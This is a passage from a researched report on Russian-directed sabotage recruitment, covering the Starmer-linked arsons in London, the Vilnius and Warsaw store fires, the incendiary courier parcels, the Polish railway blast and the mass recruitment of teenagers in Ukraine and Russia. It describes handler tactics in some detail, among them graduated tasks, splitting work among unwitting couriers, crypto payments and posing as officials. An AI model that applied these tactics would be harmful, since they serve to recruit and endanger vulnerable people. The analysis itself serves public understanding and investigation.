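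The gradual build-up may also look more deliberate in hindsight than it was. According to Charter 97's summary of the *Financial Times* investigation, the handler spent seven months grooming Lavrynovych for attacks on Starmer. The judge, however, accepted that the plan had evolved with EL's requests and that nobody had intended three arsons at the outset. EL's network also offered strangers money for serious crimes without requiring a small task first. By January 2025 Direct Action had promised £4,000 to anyone who would burn a police car, and in April EL offered $1,000 in a Russian-language chat for burning an army recruitment office in Ukraine. Perhaps EL was making many offers at every level of seriousness, and Lavrynovych kept accepting enough of them to become involved in the arsons.

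Lavrynovych may also have continued in the hope of being paid for the first fire. He had received nothing for burning the car, so he had a reason to stay on good terms with the person who owed him money. Carpiuc said that Lavrynovych urgently needed money by 10 May, and Lavrynovych set the first house fire in the early hours of 11 May. Earl's recruits in London also considered further work after the Leyton fire, although they were furious about not being paid. This explanation is plausible, but the judge found only that Lavrynovych was still keen to earn cash any way he could, and nobody has shown that he burned the doors to collect the fee for the car.

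A recruit may keep working because he fears being reported to the police or being harmed. By the time a handler assigns serious jobs, the handler may have the recruit's name and films of his crimes, and could send them to the police. There is no sign that EL threatened to do this, although shortly before the arrest he wrote "Don't worry, I won't set you up", so evidently at least one of them had considered the possibility. Lavrynovych described a threat of harm. He said he feared for himself and his family, and he was sharing a flat with his grandmother.

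The prosecutor, Duncan Atkinson, argued that the messages showed a "good working relationship" and a readiness to recruit others. He also pointed out that Lavrynovych had answered no when an officer asked him, at the end of his first interview, whether anyone was putting pressure on him. Lavrynovych replied that he had been stressed and afraid that the police would not be on his side, according to Nation.Cymru's *Starmer arson accused quizzed over 'golden opportunity' to protect grandmother* (2026). When Atkinson suggested that his motive was money, he said that EL had threatened him but that he also needed to support his family. Garnham listed his poverty, but not threats, among the mitigating factors. Lavrynovych's claim that he was threatened may be true, but it rests mainly on his own word, and he had lied to the police about much else.

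Ignorance of the purpose is the best supported explanation, since the judge made a finding about it and EL's messages show when he disclosed the target. It may also have made Lavrynovych more willing. After his arrest he called President Putin a "terrorist", according to Charter 97, and he had refused the Southall posters partly because he could read what was on them, whereas a car had no slogan on it and gave him less to object to.

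Davis reports a similar reaction among professional graffiti artists whom the same network approached on Facebook and Telegram to paint Islamic texts in British cities. They all withdrew when they noticed how odd the commission was. One wall chosen for a verse of the Qur'an belonged to a Conservative Party club. Unlike the artists, who looked into the commission, Lavrynovych never asked why EL wanted the car burned. The judge thought he would have done whatever EL wanted, whoever EL was working for.

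### Prices and non-payment

According to RUSI, recruits have been offered a few dollars to spray graffiti, $400 to put up a camera and as much as $10,000 for the most serious crimes, including murder. The top figure matches what Privet Bot offered the invented Estonian, Valeri Ivanov. Most payments fell between a few hundred and a few thousand euros. One former Polish intelligence officer estimated that money was the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland. The estimate agrees with what British courts found about Earl and Lavrynovych.

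One participant said that Ukrainians often get offers of about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe receive. EL's offers suggest that pay may depend as much on where the recruit lives as on nationality. He offered Lavrynovych, a Ukrainian in London, £3,000 for burning a car, not far below the £4,000 that Direct Action had advertised to the British far right for a police car. For burning a recruitment office in Ukraine, surely a more dangerous job, he offered $1,000, about a quarter as much as for the London car. That offer also included help to leave the country and a Russian passport or passage to Europe, which could be worth more than the cash to a man who faced conscription.

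All these figures are offers, and recruits often do not receive what the handler promised. The handler has little reason to pay for the last job, because the recruit does not know the handler's name, cannot go to the police without confessing and may soon be in prison. Paying for the small jobs makes more sense, because it costs little and persuades the recruit that the large sum will come too. Lavrynovych's experience fits this. According to the *Financial Times*, EL paid him for earlier work but not for the fires. EL may not have planned to cheat him, however, since EL had just promised to pay when the police arrived, and sending money to a man under arrest would have been pointless.

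Failing to pay recruits can also make it harder for handlers to find new ones. Flanagan warned anyone tempted by such work that "you will not get paid as you are promised", and some participants in Warsaw wanted awareness campaigns to make the same point. If enough potential recruits believed it, handlers would have to pay in advance or find people who had not heard the warning.

Some recruits receive cash or goods. RUSI describes couriers who carried cash across borders, and intermediaries with respectable jobs who passed money through their ordinary bank accounts. The 18-year-old convicted of burning an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 got a used car instead of the €10,000 he had been promised. Delivering cash or a car requires someone on the spot, which remote recruitment is supposed to avoid.

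### Why handlers use cryptocurrency, and what tracing reveals

Payment is usually in cryptocurrency, which investigators can sometimes trace. Bitcoin and most similar currencies record every transfer on a public ledger, the blockchain, which shows the amount and the sending and receiving addresses. The addresses carry no names, but an investigator who learns that one belongs to a suspect can follow the money backwards and forwards from there.

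RUSI's experts thought that handlers choose cryptocurrency mainly because it is easy to start using, many businesses that exchange it for cash do not check customers' identities, and the money can pass through several intermediaries. The payments they examined were small and unsophisticated. In both cases that the study traces, the payers did not use specialised tools to obscure a transfer's origin. RUSI concludes that Russia puts speed and ease ahead of its agents' security.

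Investigators can fail to trace even a simple payment to a person. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, took on reconnaissance tasks in Poland in 2024 and received roughly $600 in Bitcoin. Analysts followed the money back to a mining pool, a group of thousands of people who combine their computers to process Bitcoin transactions and share the new coins they receive as a reward. Coins from a pool therefore do not lead back to one identifiable person.

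The tracing showed how much Pavan received and where the coins came from, but not who paid him. RUSI reports a belief that his recruiter worked for the FSB, which the payment trail alone cannot confirm. The trail did show that Pavan, who was staying in Denmark, had to travel to Poland to turn the Bitcoin into cash. RUSI regards this conversion as the most vulnerable point in the chain, because the recruit has to deal with a business that the authorities can regulate or watch.

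Analysts learned more from tracing payments in another case, which a participant from the blockchain-analysis industry described and attributed to the GRU. Three saboteurs in Europe each received around $1,000 in Tether, a digital token designed to be worth one US dollar. Analysts traced all three payments to one broker's wallet and, before that, to a single source, probably a business in Ukraine that exchanged cash for cryptocurrency. If someone had given that business cash, the ledger would not record who they were. As with Pavan, the analysts could not trace the money to a handler.

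But the shared wallet tied the three recruits to one another and gave investigators a way to look for more, since anyone else it had paid might be working for the same handler. RUSI suggests that police could use such a pattern to identify new saboteurs as the payments happen. They would also need other intelligence, because a broker may have ordinary customers too, and a $1,000 transfer from a currency dealer is not suspicious by itself.

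The *Financial Times* applied the same method to Lavrynovych. He had sent EL a cryptocurrency address for payment, and the newspaper's analysis supported his claim that he was never paid for the fires. Protos' *Russia offered crypto to firebomb Sir Keir Starmer's home, report* says the address had received other funds from wallets traced back to Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange under American sanctions. This link is consistent with a Russian paymaster but does little to identify one, since Garantex has processed up to $20 billion in Tether.

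In all these cases, analysts needed a recruit's wallet address before they could trace anything. RUSI found that the authorities usually identify a handler's wallet only after making an arrest, and by then the recruit has often done the job.

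## The Vilnius, Warsaw and parcel attacks: recruits used across several countries

Earl and Lavrynovych did all their jobs within reach of home. Daniil Bardadim, a Ukrainian teenager, accepted a job in Warsaw in 2024, carried it out in Vilnius and went back to Warsaw for his reward. Lithuanian police detained him before he could carry out another attack in Riga. Investigators have since linked some of the people who directed him to four incendiary parcels sent from Vilnius in July 2024.

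### The IKEA fire in Vilnius

Bardadim left Ukraine after the Russian invasion and was recruited in Poland, according to Polskie Radio's *Lithuania sentences teenager for Ikea arson linked to Russian intelligence* (2025). Lithuanian prosecutors say that he and another person agreed at a secret meeting in Warsaw to burn and blow up shopping centres in Lithuania and Latvia. ABC News' *Lithuania says Russian military intelligence was behind an arson attack* reported that the reward was to be €10,000 and a BMW. So although the people giving the orders may have stayed in Russia, at least one intermediary met the recruits in person.

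A device left in the IKEA store on 9 May 2024 ignited overnight and caused about €485,000 of damage. According to Euronews' *Lithuania says Russian military intelligence behind Ikea arson attack in Vilnius*, Bardadim filmed the fire, sent the footage and collected the BMW in Warsaw. RUSI treated the car as a substitute for the cash, but the prosecutors said it was part of the deal from the start.

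Polish prosecutors accuse two more Ukrainians of involvement in the same fire. Polish privacy law allows the press to publish only their first names and initials. Polskie Radio's *Poland files charges over Russian-linked arson campaign targeting retail stores* (2026) reports that Oleksandr H. allegedly prepared and placed the device, and that Vitalii K. allegedly arranged transport for the attackers, hid vehicles and helped a suspect escape.

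Bardadim pleaded guilty, and in November 2025 a Vilnius court sentenced him to three years and four months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for four years, according to AP's *Lithuanian court convicts man in arson attack on IKEA store last year*. He was 17 when he set the fire, which may help explain why his sentence was much shorter than those in London.

Lithuania's prosecutor general said there were reasonable grounds to believe that Russian military intelligence had organised and paid for the attack. Dom (2025) reports that the court found Bardadim had acted for Russian security services. That is a stronger attribution than any court made in the Starmer case, though a defendant who pleads guilty has little reason to dispute who was behind the attack.

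### The Marywilska fire in Warsaw

On 12 May, three days after the IKEA fire, a fire destroyed Marywilska 44, a Warsaw shopping centre where more than 700 traders ran about 1,400 shops and stalls. Investigators spent 121 days examining the ruins and questioned 530 people who had suffered losses. In May 2025 two Polish ministers announced that Russian special services had ordered the fire and that a person in Russia whose identity was known had directed it, according to ABW's *Wspólne oświadczenie Ministra Sprawiedliwości Prokuratora Generalnego*.

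The ministers also said the authorities had arrested some of the perpetrators and identified the rest. But in December 2025 the Justice Ministry wrote, in reply to a parliamentary question, that the investigation had not established who actually set the fire (Myrcha, 2025). Prosecutors repeated this when they filed new charges in March 2026.

According to Notes from Poland's *Four go on trial in Warsaw over arson attacks* (2026), prosecutors found that Bardadim filmed the Marywilska fire and the emergency services' response that night on orders from a handler in Russia. But Weiss and Kopaleishvili (2025), in *Revealed*, an investigation for the news site VSquare, say he set fire to both the IKEA store and Marywilska. The prosecutors' version is more credible, because they had good reason to charge him with the more serious crime of arson at Marywilska if they could support it.

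If they are right, one person lit the fire and another filmed it as proof that the job was done. This would have solved a problem EL had in London, where the arsonist was responsible for the film and had a financial interest in what it showed. It would also mean that the cameraman, if arrested, could not name the arsonist.

In September 2025 a Warsaw court convicted three Ukrainians of belonging to the network. Myrcha notes that they were not charged with sabotage for a foreign intelligence service, so the verdicts do little to establish who ordered the attacks.

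The trial of Oleksandr H., Vitalii K. and two other men opened on 12 October 2026. The charges do include that offence for Oleksandr H. and a Belarusian, Stepan K., whom prosecutors accuse of burning an OBI hardware store in Warsaw in April 2024. The court closed the whole trial to the public to protect an important state interest, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Warszawa/ Trwa rozprawa w procesie o podpalenie m.in. hali przy ul. Marywilskiej* (2026). The public may therefore learn the verdict but not the evidence for it.

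Lithuania had not yet handed Bardadim over when the trial began, so the court separated his case. Super Express' *Daniil B. doprowadzony do sądu. Kolejna rozprawa w sprawie podpalenia Marywilskiej 44* reported that he first appeared on 5 November, also behind closed doors. Two alleged ringleaders, Serhii Chalyi and Oleksandr Varyvoda, are still at large.

### How the parcels reached the post

On 19 July 2024 a man in Vilnius sent two parcels to Britain through the courier company DHL and two to Poland through DPD. All four contained incendiary devices hidden among ordinary consumer goods. According to a statement by Lithuanian prosecutors, which the country's State Security Department (VSD) also published, the coordinators split the work into tasks such as transport, storage, handover and arming, and gave them to people who mostly had no connection with one another. The coordinators found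 these recruits through acquaintances and on Telegram, often chose people in social difficulty, and paid them in cryptocurrency.

Weiss and Kopaleishvili reconstructed the route from Western intelligence documents and interviews with one of the men involved and with relatives of the suspects. In their account, Andrei Baburov, who ran a logistics firm in St Petersburg, heard from an old navy friend that their former submarine commander, who was seriously ill, wanted a package taken from Riga to relatives in Vilnius. Baburov felt he could not refuse, and asked Vasily Kovacs, a 62-year-old Ukrainian in Latvia and the father of his godson, for help.

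Kovacs and two nephews drove the package to Vilnius in late June, but no relatives appeared. He left the car unlocked while he went to charge his phone, and the package was gone when he returned.

The man who had taken it, Vyacheslav Chebanenko, got his orders from a Telegram account called "Jarik Deppa". He divided the contents into four parcels in a rented flat, armed them and left. Aleksandras Šuranovas was supposed to collect and post them, but he got lost and never found the flat. Jarik Deppa then sent Chebanenko back to disarm the devices and pack everything up again.

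The package then went to the Lithuanian city of Kaunas, on to Moldova by a route the reporters could not establish, and back to Riga by tourist bus. Kovacs had been hurt in a motorcycle accident and Baburov could not reach him, so he turned to another former shipmate, a 73-year-old in Riga, and won him over with photographs from their navy days. The shipmate's stepson fetched the package from the bus station after midnight.

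Kovacs had begun to wonder why a delivery that could go by post needed so many couriers, but he drove it to Vilnius a second time. Two more men moved it to Kaunas and back, and one of them, Vladyslav Derkavets, armed the parcels in a hotel. Šuranovas found the place this time.

| Person | Alleged task | What he reportedly knew | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasily Kovacs | Drove the package from Riga to Vilnius twice | Thought it held massage pillows, a relative says | On trial in Vilnius; denies the charges |
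| Vyacheslav Chebanenko | Collected, divided, armed and disarmed it | That the parcels were dangerous, if he armed them | Indicted in Poland |
| Vladislav Barkov | Moved and stored it in Kaunas | Unknown | Apparently indicted in Poland |
| Vladyslav Derkavets | Fetched it from Kaunas and armed the parcels | That the parcels were dangerous, if he armed them | Apparently indicted in Poland |
| Aleksandras Šuranovas | Posted the four parcels | Enough to use a false name, if the reporters are right | On trial in Vilnius |

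"Apparently" in the table means that a first name and initial in the Polish indictment match the man the reporters name. Kovacs could have believed the package was a parcel for somebody's relatives. The men who armed the devices could not have believed that, although nothing published shows that they knew about the aircraft or the wider plan. Latvian police found a pistol with its serial number scraped off and what looked like a phone jammer at Kovacs's home. This makes him look less like an innocent pensioner, but it is not evidence of what he thought was in the package.

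Kovacs also differs from the London recruits in that no stranger hired him. He trusted Baburov, and because of that trust he made a second trip even though he was already suspicious. *An Old Acquaintance From Russia Contacted Me* (Pihlak and Roonemaa, 2025) describes a similar approach in Estonia, where the authorities arrested two more suspects. An intelligence service that cannot vet people itself can use relationships that others built over decades, and the people in them may not know they are working for it.

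Dividing the work this way was slow. The devices spent nearly a month on the road and crossed the borders of Poland and the Baltic states at least five times. About a dozen people handled them or arranged their transport, and a wrong turn and a motorcycle accident each disrupted the plan. A professional could have driven the package to a post office in a day, but he would have known all the details of the operation that the couriers didn't.

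### The fires and the danger to aircraft

The first parcel ignited at Leipzig airport at 5:45 a.m. on 20 July, shortly before workers were due to load it onto a plane for Britain. The second burned in a DPD truck near Warsaw the next day, and the third in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham on 22 July. The fourth failed to ignite, and Polish officers seized it. Prosecutors put the damage at 2.9 million złoty, or about €690,000, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland charges five over plot to send explosive courier packages* (2026).

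That is less than the Leyton fire cost. The parcels alarmed governments because one of them might have caught fire in flight. LRT's *Топ-менеджер DHL в деле о самовозгорающихся посылках* (2026) reported that a DHL manager told the Vilnius court in August 2026 that the company had been lucky the plane was late. Thomas Haldenwang, who headed Germany's domestic intelligence service at the time, also said it was by chance that the parcel caught fire on the ground.

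It is less clear whether the senders wanted to bring down a plane. Sytas reported for Reuters that Lithuanian security officials said the four parcels were a test for a plot to set off explosions on cargo flights to the United States. Polish prosecutors say the group also sent two harmless parcels from Warsaw to the United States and Canada to learn the routes and delivery times, which supports the officials' view. But the parcel that reached Birmingham had also gone by air and ignited only in the warehouse, so the July fires alone do not establish the senders' intent.

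Because of the test parcels, air freight companies and regulators had to worry about every route the group had studied, including those where nothing had burned. In the following months, the US Transportation Security Administration added security measures for some US-bound cargo. In Poland, the Internal Security Agency (ABW) worked on the investigation with the civil aviation authority, according to ABW's *Sprawa paczek z mechanizmami samozapłonu* (2026).

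Washington also warned President Putin that it would hold Moscow responsible for "enabling terrorism" if the sabotage caused casualties in the United States. The Moscow Times (2025), which cites the *New York Times* for the warning, notes that the parcel explosions then stopped. The warning may explain this, but so could the arrests. Russia's embassy in Berlin called the allegations "paranoia".

### How investigators connected the cases

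At first, each country had evidence of only part of the plot. Germany had a burned container, Britain a warehouse fire, and Poland a burned truck and the one intact device. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, set up a joint team from Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Britain. By comparing cases, the investigators learned of the two test parcels and found two more like them in Amsterdam. They have identified 22 suspects, according to Eurojust's *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026). During searches, police seized finished explosive devices that they suspect were meant for other attacks.

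Lithuanian prosecutors say several of the parcel coordinators also had links to the IKEA fire. Weiss and Kopaleishvili give more detail, much of it from unnamed officials. They identify the man behind the Jarik Deppa account as Yaroslav Mikhailov, a Russian smuggler, and report that he was also involved in the IKEA and Marywilska fires. They also say that when police caught Bardadim, he was carrying the same type of incendiary material that was in the parcels, and that Šuranovas had given it to him. If so, Bardadim's supplier was still able to post four parcels two months after the arrest.

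Several others seem to have worked more than once. Derkavets had already laundered money for another Telegram account, "VWarrior", and unnamed sources link him to a fire at a DIY store in Łódź. Stepan K., the alleged OBI arsonist, already faced charges over eight other crimes, including an attempt to burn a warehouse in Gdańsk, according to Ukrinform's *Russian sabotage*. Investigators also link him to a Polish criminal gang.

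Reusing recruits makes sense for a handler, since someone who has already carried out an arson is less of a risk than a stranger. But it also removes much of the protection gained by splitting up the tasks. Kovacs could not have led police to the IKEA fire because he knew nothing about it, whereas Šuranovas and Mikhailov could have if they did work on both operations.

There is less evidence about the people higher up the chain of command. Lithuanian prosecutors say only that the organisers had links to Russian military intelligence. Weiss and Kopaleishvili call Mikhailov a middle manager for the GRU. They think his controller was the person behind VWarrior, an account that the *Wall Street Journal* attributes to a GRU special-tasks department created in 2023. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims. Poland has asked Azerbaijan, where Mikhailov is reportedly hiding, to extradite him.

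The Vilnius parcel trial opened on 17 April 2026. Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026) lists five defendants, among them Šuranovas, Kovacs and Kovacs's nephew Vadim Borsuk, whom police had earlier arrested and released. Diena.lt's *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla* reports that the court was still hearing evidence in October, including a recording in which someone urges others to delete their messages. The defendants face between five years and life in prison on the charge of belonging to a terrorist group. Polish prosecutors indicted five other people in January 2026, who could also get life.

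### The railway explosion of November 2025

On 15 November 2025 an explosive went off under a freight train at Mika, on the railway that runs from Warsaw through Lublin to the Ukrainian border. Polish prosecutors accuse two Ukrainians, Oleksandr K. and Yevhenii I., of planting it. They say the men also fixed metal objects to the track at Gołąb, on the same line, and that these could have derailed a train. Both men left for Belarus the day after the explosion, according to h.ua's *Польща передала до суду обвинувачний акт у диверсії проти залізниці* (2026).

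The two railway suspects were more experienced than recruits who answer an advertisement. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, told parliament that they had worked with Russian services for a long time and had entered Poland from Belarus, and that a Ukrainian court had already convicted one of them of sabotage. Bardadim also travelled for his work, but he moved between countries whose police could arrest him and hand him over to one another, while the railway suspects had somewhere to go beyond the reach of those police.

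According to the indictment, the attackers wanted to frighten people and sway public opinion as well as damage a railway (Zoria, 2026, *Poland charges a Ukrainian helper in Russia's plot*). Lithuanian prosecutors had described the purpose of the IKEA fire in similar terms.

Even experienced men seem to have needed local help. Prosecutors say that a third Ukrainian, Volodymyr B., drove Yevhenii I. to the area around Mika and Gołąb in September 2025 to choose the spots, and later gave both men logistical support. Interpol has issued notices for the two who left. Volodymyr B. was still within reach of the Polish authorities, who indicted him on 28 October 2026. He faces up to life in prison.

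## Mass recruitment of civilians and teenagers inside Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, says Russia has recruited more than nine times as many people inside Ukraine since 2024 as there are in Schuurman's dataset of covert operations in Europe. Russia accuses Ukraine of recruiting Russians in the same way, and Russian courts now convict about a hundred people a year of sabotage. Each government denies the other's accusations. The Washington Post compared their figures in *Inside the shadow war between Russia and Ukraine that exploits teens* but could not verify either side's.

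### The Ukrainian figures

Between spring 2024 and mid-2025, Ukraine detained more than 700 recruits, about 175 of them under 18, according to Perepechko's *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*. The number came from SBU spokesman Artem Dekhtyarenko, who had told Ukrinform (2025) earlier that year that 22% of the people the service had exposed were minors. Another 55% were "unemployed and other persons with a criminal record", a category that may include some people who had jobs.

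Later counts are higher, but they cover different periods and use different words for what happened to the recruits. BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* gives the SBU's count for late 2025, and Reuters' *Ukrainian teens are committing acts of betrayal* gives one for a longer period, starting with the invasion. InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026) has the newest figures. It cites the SBU as saying that 365 minors made up 26.4% of all recruits since 2024, which implies a total of about 1,380.

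| Published | Who counted | What they counted | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | SBU | More than 700 people detained since spring 2024 | About 175 |
| November 2025 | SBU | More than 800 recruits identified in two years | 240 |
| 2026 | SBU | More than 1,100 people accused since the invasion | One in five |
| February 2026 | Prosecutor General's Office | Minors involved in crimes possibly linked to Russia | 240, with 102 detained |
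| November 2026 | SBU | About 1,380 recruits since 2024 | 365 |
| November 2026 | Prosecutor General's Office | Minors charged as Russian recruits since the invasion | 45, with 23 convicted |

The figures in the last two rows differ widely. Some of the 365 were probably too young to charge, since criminal responsibility for sabotage starts at 14 and the SBU says some recruits were 11. Prosecutors may also count only cases in which they can prove a Russian recruiter was involved. Neither body has explained the difference. The 365 is therefore a security service's estimate, of which courts have so far confirmed 23.

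For the same reason, the Washington Post can hardly be right that Ukraine has identified and proved in court about 1,400 Russian-linked operations in two years. If a quarter of those arrested were minors, as the newspaper says, there should be several hundred convicted teenagers.

### From burning vehicles to planting bombs

The campaign began in spring 2024 with arson. Handlers wanted recruits to burn military vehicles and relay cabinets, the metal boxes beside railway tracks that hold signalling equipment. By autumn, Ukraine had arrested more than 150 people for burning military vehicles, according to Bukvy's *Russian intelligence recruit Ukrainian minors for arsons of military vehicles*, which summarises an investigation by the reporting team Schemes. One handler reportedly said the payments came from "state funds". Schemes concluded that Russia used the fires to suggest that a Ukrainian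 underground was resisting mobilisation.

Reuters followed one group of boys in the Chernihiv region for a year and read nearly a hundred pages of court documents. In September 2024 a schoolfriend told Vitalii, who was 15, about a job from a man called "Sania", who posed as a Ukrainian patriot on Telegram. Sania had first asked one of the boys to burn military vehicles, which the boy's lawyer says he did not do, and then switched the target to railway equipment. The boys set fire to relay cabinets, filmed them, put out the flames with water they had brought and sent off the film.

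Justice Info's *The young agents of Russia* reports that Sania paid 14,000 hryvnias, about $320, for that first fire, and that Vitalii's share was $23. A few weeks later a railway worker caught some of the boys at a second fire, who named the rest to police. The others went home, but Vitalii spent more than a year in detention because his mother could not raise bail of about $6,000.

Vitalii's lawyer, Yevheniy Muzychuk, accepts that the boys damaged property but denies that they meant to harm Ukraine, an intent that the sabotage charge requires. Prosecutors reply that the boys had heard repeated warnings about Russians recruiting teenagers to attack railways. The boys face up to ten years in prison if the court agrees with the prosecutors.

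Sympathy for Russia seems an even less likely motive in another Chernihiv case. In March 2025 Mykhailo S., aged 17, set fire to a relay cabinet at the city's station in daylight for a promised $180. A passer-by raised the alarm, and the fire only blackened the cabinet. A month earlier, a bomb in Mykolaiv had killed three Ukrainian deminers and wounded Mykhailo's stepfather, who served with them and died of his injuries that August. The court convicted Mykhailo of treason and gave him a five-year suspended sentence.

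The Mykolaiv bomb was part of a shift towards recruiting children for bombings, which Dekhtyarenko said Russian services began doing in large numbers at the start of 2025. By June 2026 the police had recorded 22 terrorist attacks that year, including plots they had stopped during preparation, and 18 of them involved homemade explosive devices. Andriy Nebytov, deputy head of the National Police, told RBC-Ukraine (2026) that officers had solved 18 of the 22 and detained 24 people, six of them aged 16 or 17. He said the recruiter had used Telegram in 82% of the solved cases.

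"Vlad", whose real name the BBC withheld, went through both phases within weeks in 2025. He was 17 and had posted on Telegram that he was looking for remote work. A man calling himself Roman answered within half an hour and sent him to collect a grenade. It was not there, but Roman paid him $30 anyway. Vlad then burned a conscription centre's van for a promised $1,500 and received about $100. Roman said he would pay the rest, plus another $2,000, if Vlad planted a bomb in another conscription van in the western city of Rivne.

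According to Vlad, the handler openly used the unpaid fee as a reason to accept the next job. An unpaid fee may also have kept Lavrynovych working for EL. Vlad travelled 500 miles and connected the bomb, but SBU officers were watching him. He is awaiting trial and could get 12 years in prison. He told the BBC that he did not support Russia but that "nobody likes conscription officers".

Some recent recruits allegedly killed people in person. Police are investigating the poisoning of 23 soldiers on Russian orders, and the suspects include seven girls under 18, according to Radio Svoboda's *Від «легкого заробітку» до вбивства військових* (2026). Investigators say one of the girls, a 14-year-old in Rivne, drugged and strangled a soldier in January 2026 during a video call with her handler. The handler had messaged the soldier using her name and photograph. She reportedly believed she was helping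 a Russian she had met online, who had promised to get her to occupied territory. Her case has gone to court, but there is no verdict yet.

### Recruits killed by the bombs they carried

At least four bombs killed the people carrying them in February and March 2025. New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* describes the first three, including one that killed a 21-year-old man at an enlistment office in Rivne on 1 February while his handlers watched through his phone. Four days later, a man handed a package to soldiers outside a recruitment centre in Kamianets-Podilskyi, and it exploded, killing him and injuring four others.

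On 14 February a 42-year-old woman put down a bag beside three military deminers outside a café in Mykolaiv. Her handler had told her that she was delivering a large sum of money. The bag exploded, killing her and the three soldiers. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 had built the bomb and passed it to her, so neither they nor she had to know the whole plan. Russian media then suggested that she was a grieving mother who had taken revenge on army recruiters for the death of her only son, but her child was alive and the soldiers had nothing to do with recruitment.

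The fourth case is the best documented, although the most important part of the account comes from the SBU itself. On 11 March two college friends aged 15 and 17 were carrying a homemade bomb towards the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk. They had built it and a second bomb in a flat that the handler paid for. According to the SBU, Russian officers tracked the boys by GPS and detonated the bomb in their bag before they reached the drop-off point. The older boy died, the younger lost his legs, and two passers-by were hurt.

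Somebody probably triggered the bombs remotely, although the SBU has an interest in telling teenagers that Russia wants to kill them. Homemade bombs can go off by accident, but the second bomb exploded in the flat at the same time as the first, and two accidents at once would be a strange coincidence. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian intelligence recruited teenagers for terrorist attack in western Ukraine, SBU claims* also notes reports of explosions both near the station and in a high-rise building.

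Who did so, and why, is less certain. The SBU says Russian services kill recruits to get rid of witnesses. That may be true of the Ivano-Frankivsk case, where the bomb exploded too early to hit its apparent target. At Mykolaiv and Kamianets-Podilskyi, the handlers seem to have mainly wanted to kill soldiers and accepted that the carrier would die too. Vlad says he was told to leave a phone filming the van so that his handler could wait until somebody got in, a plan that did not require Vlad's death.

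Ukraine has also let people carry explosives without knowing it. In 2023 the SBU acknowledged that it had organised the lorry bombing of the Crimean bridge in October 2022, and its head at the time said many of the people involved had not been told about the plan. The lorry's driver, who died in the explosion, was a haulier rather than a Telegram recruit, but he had as little say in the risk as the woman in Mykolaiv.

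### Recruits who thought they were helping their own country

A handler who poses as a Ukrainian officer can use people who would never knowingly work for Russia. The SBU warned in 2026 that it and the police had uncovered dozens of attempts that year in which callers claimed to be from the SBU, the police or another agency and pressed people into arson and more serious crimes. Some callers had used the customer databases of online shops.

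Recruiters also target elderly people. Olena Semykina, an SBU adviser, said in February 2026 that callers tell them they must carry out a task "in the interests of the state", according to LB.ua's *Russia recruits elderly people for sabotage in Ukraine* (2026). This resembles ordinary telephone fraud, in which a supposed official frightens someone into handing over their savings, except that the victim ends up committing a crime.

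Teenagers get such calls too. In October 2026 the SBU detained a 17-year-old in the Kyiv region who had set fire to a logistics company's lorries. According to the SBU's account, reported by 24 Kanal (2026), the handlers posed as the SBU and blackmailed him into it.

Other recruits apparently thought they were playing a game. Two friends aged 15 and 16 in Kharkiv went to places on a list, photographed them and sent in descriptions for a cash prize. Perepechko reports that, according to the SBU, the FSB set up the game and Russia used the results for air strikes on the city. New Lines Magazine reports that a 14-year-old girl in Ternopil refused to help until recruiters hacked her phone and threatened to publish private photographs. She then built a bomb, and Ukrainian security services detained her when she tried to leave it near a police station.

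Such cases are probably a minority, since about 80% of the minors in a study by a Ukrainian children's organisation and prosecutors had worked for money. Russian officials have made the same accusation against callers in Ukraine since a series of fires at enlistment offices in summer 2023. In both countries, outsiders cannot easily tell how many defendants were deceived and how many only claim to have been.

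### Recruitment inside Russia

On 9 October 2026 the FSB announced that Russian courts had given 39 people aged 15 to 30 prison sentences of 10 to 26 years. It said Ukrainian services had hired them to burn aircraft, transport facilities and communications equipment and to plan sabotage on the railways. Kommersant (2026) reported that the cases came from 17 regions. Handlers had found the recruits in Telegram groups offering quick money, and afterwards blocked them or paid them much less than promised.

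That description could have come from the SBU. The two countries' services may well recruit in similar ways, since they have the same apps and a similar pool of young people short of money. But both also want to discourage people from signing up, so they have reason to warn that recruits won't be paid, whether or not it is always true. One Ukrainian teenager did receive more than $1,300 for an attack near Vinnytsia, according to the Washington Post.

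Russian court records show a steep rise in sabotage convictions. The Insider's *Number of sabotage convictions in Russia up more than 100-fold* (2026) reports that the human rights project Pervy Otdel and the research group Parubets Analytics counted eight sabotage verdicts from 2012 to 2021 and 300 since February 2022. There were 20 in 2023, 78 in 2024, 101 in 2025 and 105 in the first nine months of 2026. The "100-fold" in the title compares recent years with an earlier average of less than one verdict a year.

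Sabotage has clearly increased, but the law has also changed. Russia raised the maximum sentence for sabotage from 15 to 20 years in 2023 and lowered the age of criminal responsibility for it from 16 to 14 in 2025. The figures also include everyone convicted under the sabotage article, including people who may have acted on their own initiative.

In a separate count of minors, the independent Russian outlet Mediazona found that at least 240 had been arrested in Russia since the invasion (*Teenage saboteurs*, 2026). This count is unrelated to the two Ukrainian figures of 240, which cover children Ukraine accuses of working for Russia. The youngest minor arrested in Russia was 11. Russian police say at least 205 of the 240 had agreed to act for money, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors in terrorism and sabotage cases*.

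Most of these teenagers did not know that their targets were connected to the war. Recruiters told them that the fires were insurance fraud or part of a quarrel between businessmen. The Moscow Times' *Over 150 Russian Teenagers Convicted of Terrorism or Sabotage Since Ukraine Invasion* (2026) reports the view of Alexander Bastrykin, head of Russia's Investigative Committee, that such crimes often come from "national hatred" or support for Nazi ideas. That view fits badly with what the recruiters told the teenagers. The FSB's own account, that the 39 convicts wanted easy money, is closer to Mediazona's.

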